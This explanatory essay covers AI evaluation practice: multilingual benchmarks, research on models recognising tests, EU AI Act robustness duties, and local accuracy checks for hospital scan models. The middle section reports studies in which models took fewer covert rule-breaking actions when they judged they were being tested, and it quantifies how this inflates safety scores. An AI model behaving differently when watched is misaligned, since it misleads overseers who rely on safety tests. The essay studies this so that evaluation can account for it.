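Comparing a model's scores across languages is difficult if each language has its own questions, because one set may be harder. Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *The Belebele Benchmark*, avoided this problem by having people translate the same 900 reading-comprehension questions into 122 languages and language variants. They found that large models trained mostly on English could apply some of what they had learned to other languages, but much smaller models trained on a balanced mix of languages understood far more of them.

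The models tested are now old, but the design is still good. Because every language has the same questions, a tester can compare results question by question, and a gap between English and Swahili scores can't come from easier English passages. It could still come from poor translation, so fluent speakers need to check a sample of the translations. Translated questions also test little local knowledge. A model that understands a translated passage may still not know which form a Kenyan clinic requires.

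### When a model recognises the test

People who rely on a safety test assume that the model behaves the same way with real users. This assumption may fail if models can tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92 on a measure of discrimination where guessing gives 0.5. Both were better at spotting tests among records of agents at work than among ordinary chats.

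Recognising a test distorts a model's score only if the model then behaves differently. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. A model took fewer covert actions against its instructions when it described the situation in its written reasoning as a test of its alignment, and more when the researchers reduced its awareness of being tested.

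A simple calculation shows the effect on a safety score. Let *v*ₜ be the rate of violations when the model believes it is in a test and *v*ᵣ the rate when it believes the situation is real. If it recognises a share *d* of tests and mistakes a share *e* of real uses for tests, then

$$\text{rate in use} - \text{rate in test} = (d - e)(v_r - v_t)$$

Suppose a model breaks the rules 1% of the time when it classifies an input as a test and 5% of the time otherwise. If it classifies 80% of tests and 20% of real uses as tests, it will break the rules 1.8% of the time in testing but 4.2% of the time in real use. Adding more test items would only make the 1.8% estimate more precise. Testers can make *d* smaller by using realistic tasks, or by replaying real requests with private details removed. They can't rely on the model's output to show whether it classified an input as a test, because the output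 may not include everything that affects the answer.

### What European law asks

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Developers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and resist attacks such as adversarial inputs and tampering with training data.

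These duties were due to begin in August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 15 doesn't specify a test, a set of perturbations or a pass mark. It leaves these to technical standards, which European standards bodies had not finished when the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. Under the article alone, one developer could test a scanner model with mild blur and another with every perturbation in MedFM-Robust, and both could call their systems robust. A buyer therefore needs to see the test as well as the claim of compliance.

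### Checking a model on local inputs

Adopters should test the complete system on their own inputs before relying on it, however good the published evidence is. Results depend on the task even within one kind of product, as they did for the agents in the Princeton study.

The adopter can start with a random sample of inputs from several ordinary weeks, keeping any that are blurred, incomplete or odd. It should sample extra cases from rare but important groups. Two qualified people then label each input without seeing the model's answer and settle their disagreements. A few hundred labeled inputs are enough to reveal a large problem.

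Extra sampling means that the groups need weights. If *W*ₛ is the share of real inputs that come from group *s*,

$$\text{local accuracy} = \sum_s W_s \cdot \text{accuracy}_s$$

Suppose 90% of a hospital's scans come from a new scanner and 10% from an old one. The hospital labels 200 scans from each and finds that the model is 92% accurate on the new scanner's scans and 70% accurate on the old one's. The model's local accuracy is 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 70 = 89.8%, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points. If the hospital expected 95% based on the benchmark, the shortfall is too large to attribute to chance. Because the hospital measured each scanner separately, it also knows where the model does worse, and could stop using it on the old scanner's scans until somebody fixes the problem.

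Accuracy should also be reported separately for the questions where mistakes matter most. In GRAPE-Bench, nine in ten models failed to count the cars waiting at a junction, but recognizing whether the driver's own car had stopped for a red light mattered more for safety. He and colleagues found that some models with higher average accuracy did worse on such basic questions. Adopters can avoid being misled by the average if they decide before the test which errors would be unacceptable.

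After launch, the hospital can label a random 50 scans a month. A sudden fall from 90% to 70% would probably show up in the first month, but reliably detecting a fall to 85% would take about seven months of labels. Running a second, unrelated model on every scan gives an earlier warning. If the two start to disagree more often, the hospital can label more scans at once. Steady agreement is weaker evidence, because a new scanner setting could cause the same errors in both models. The hospital should also repeat the full check whenever the supplier changes the model or the hospital changes its equipment.
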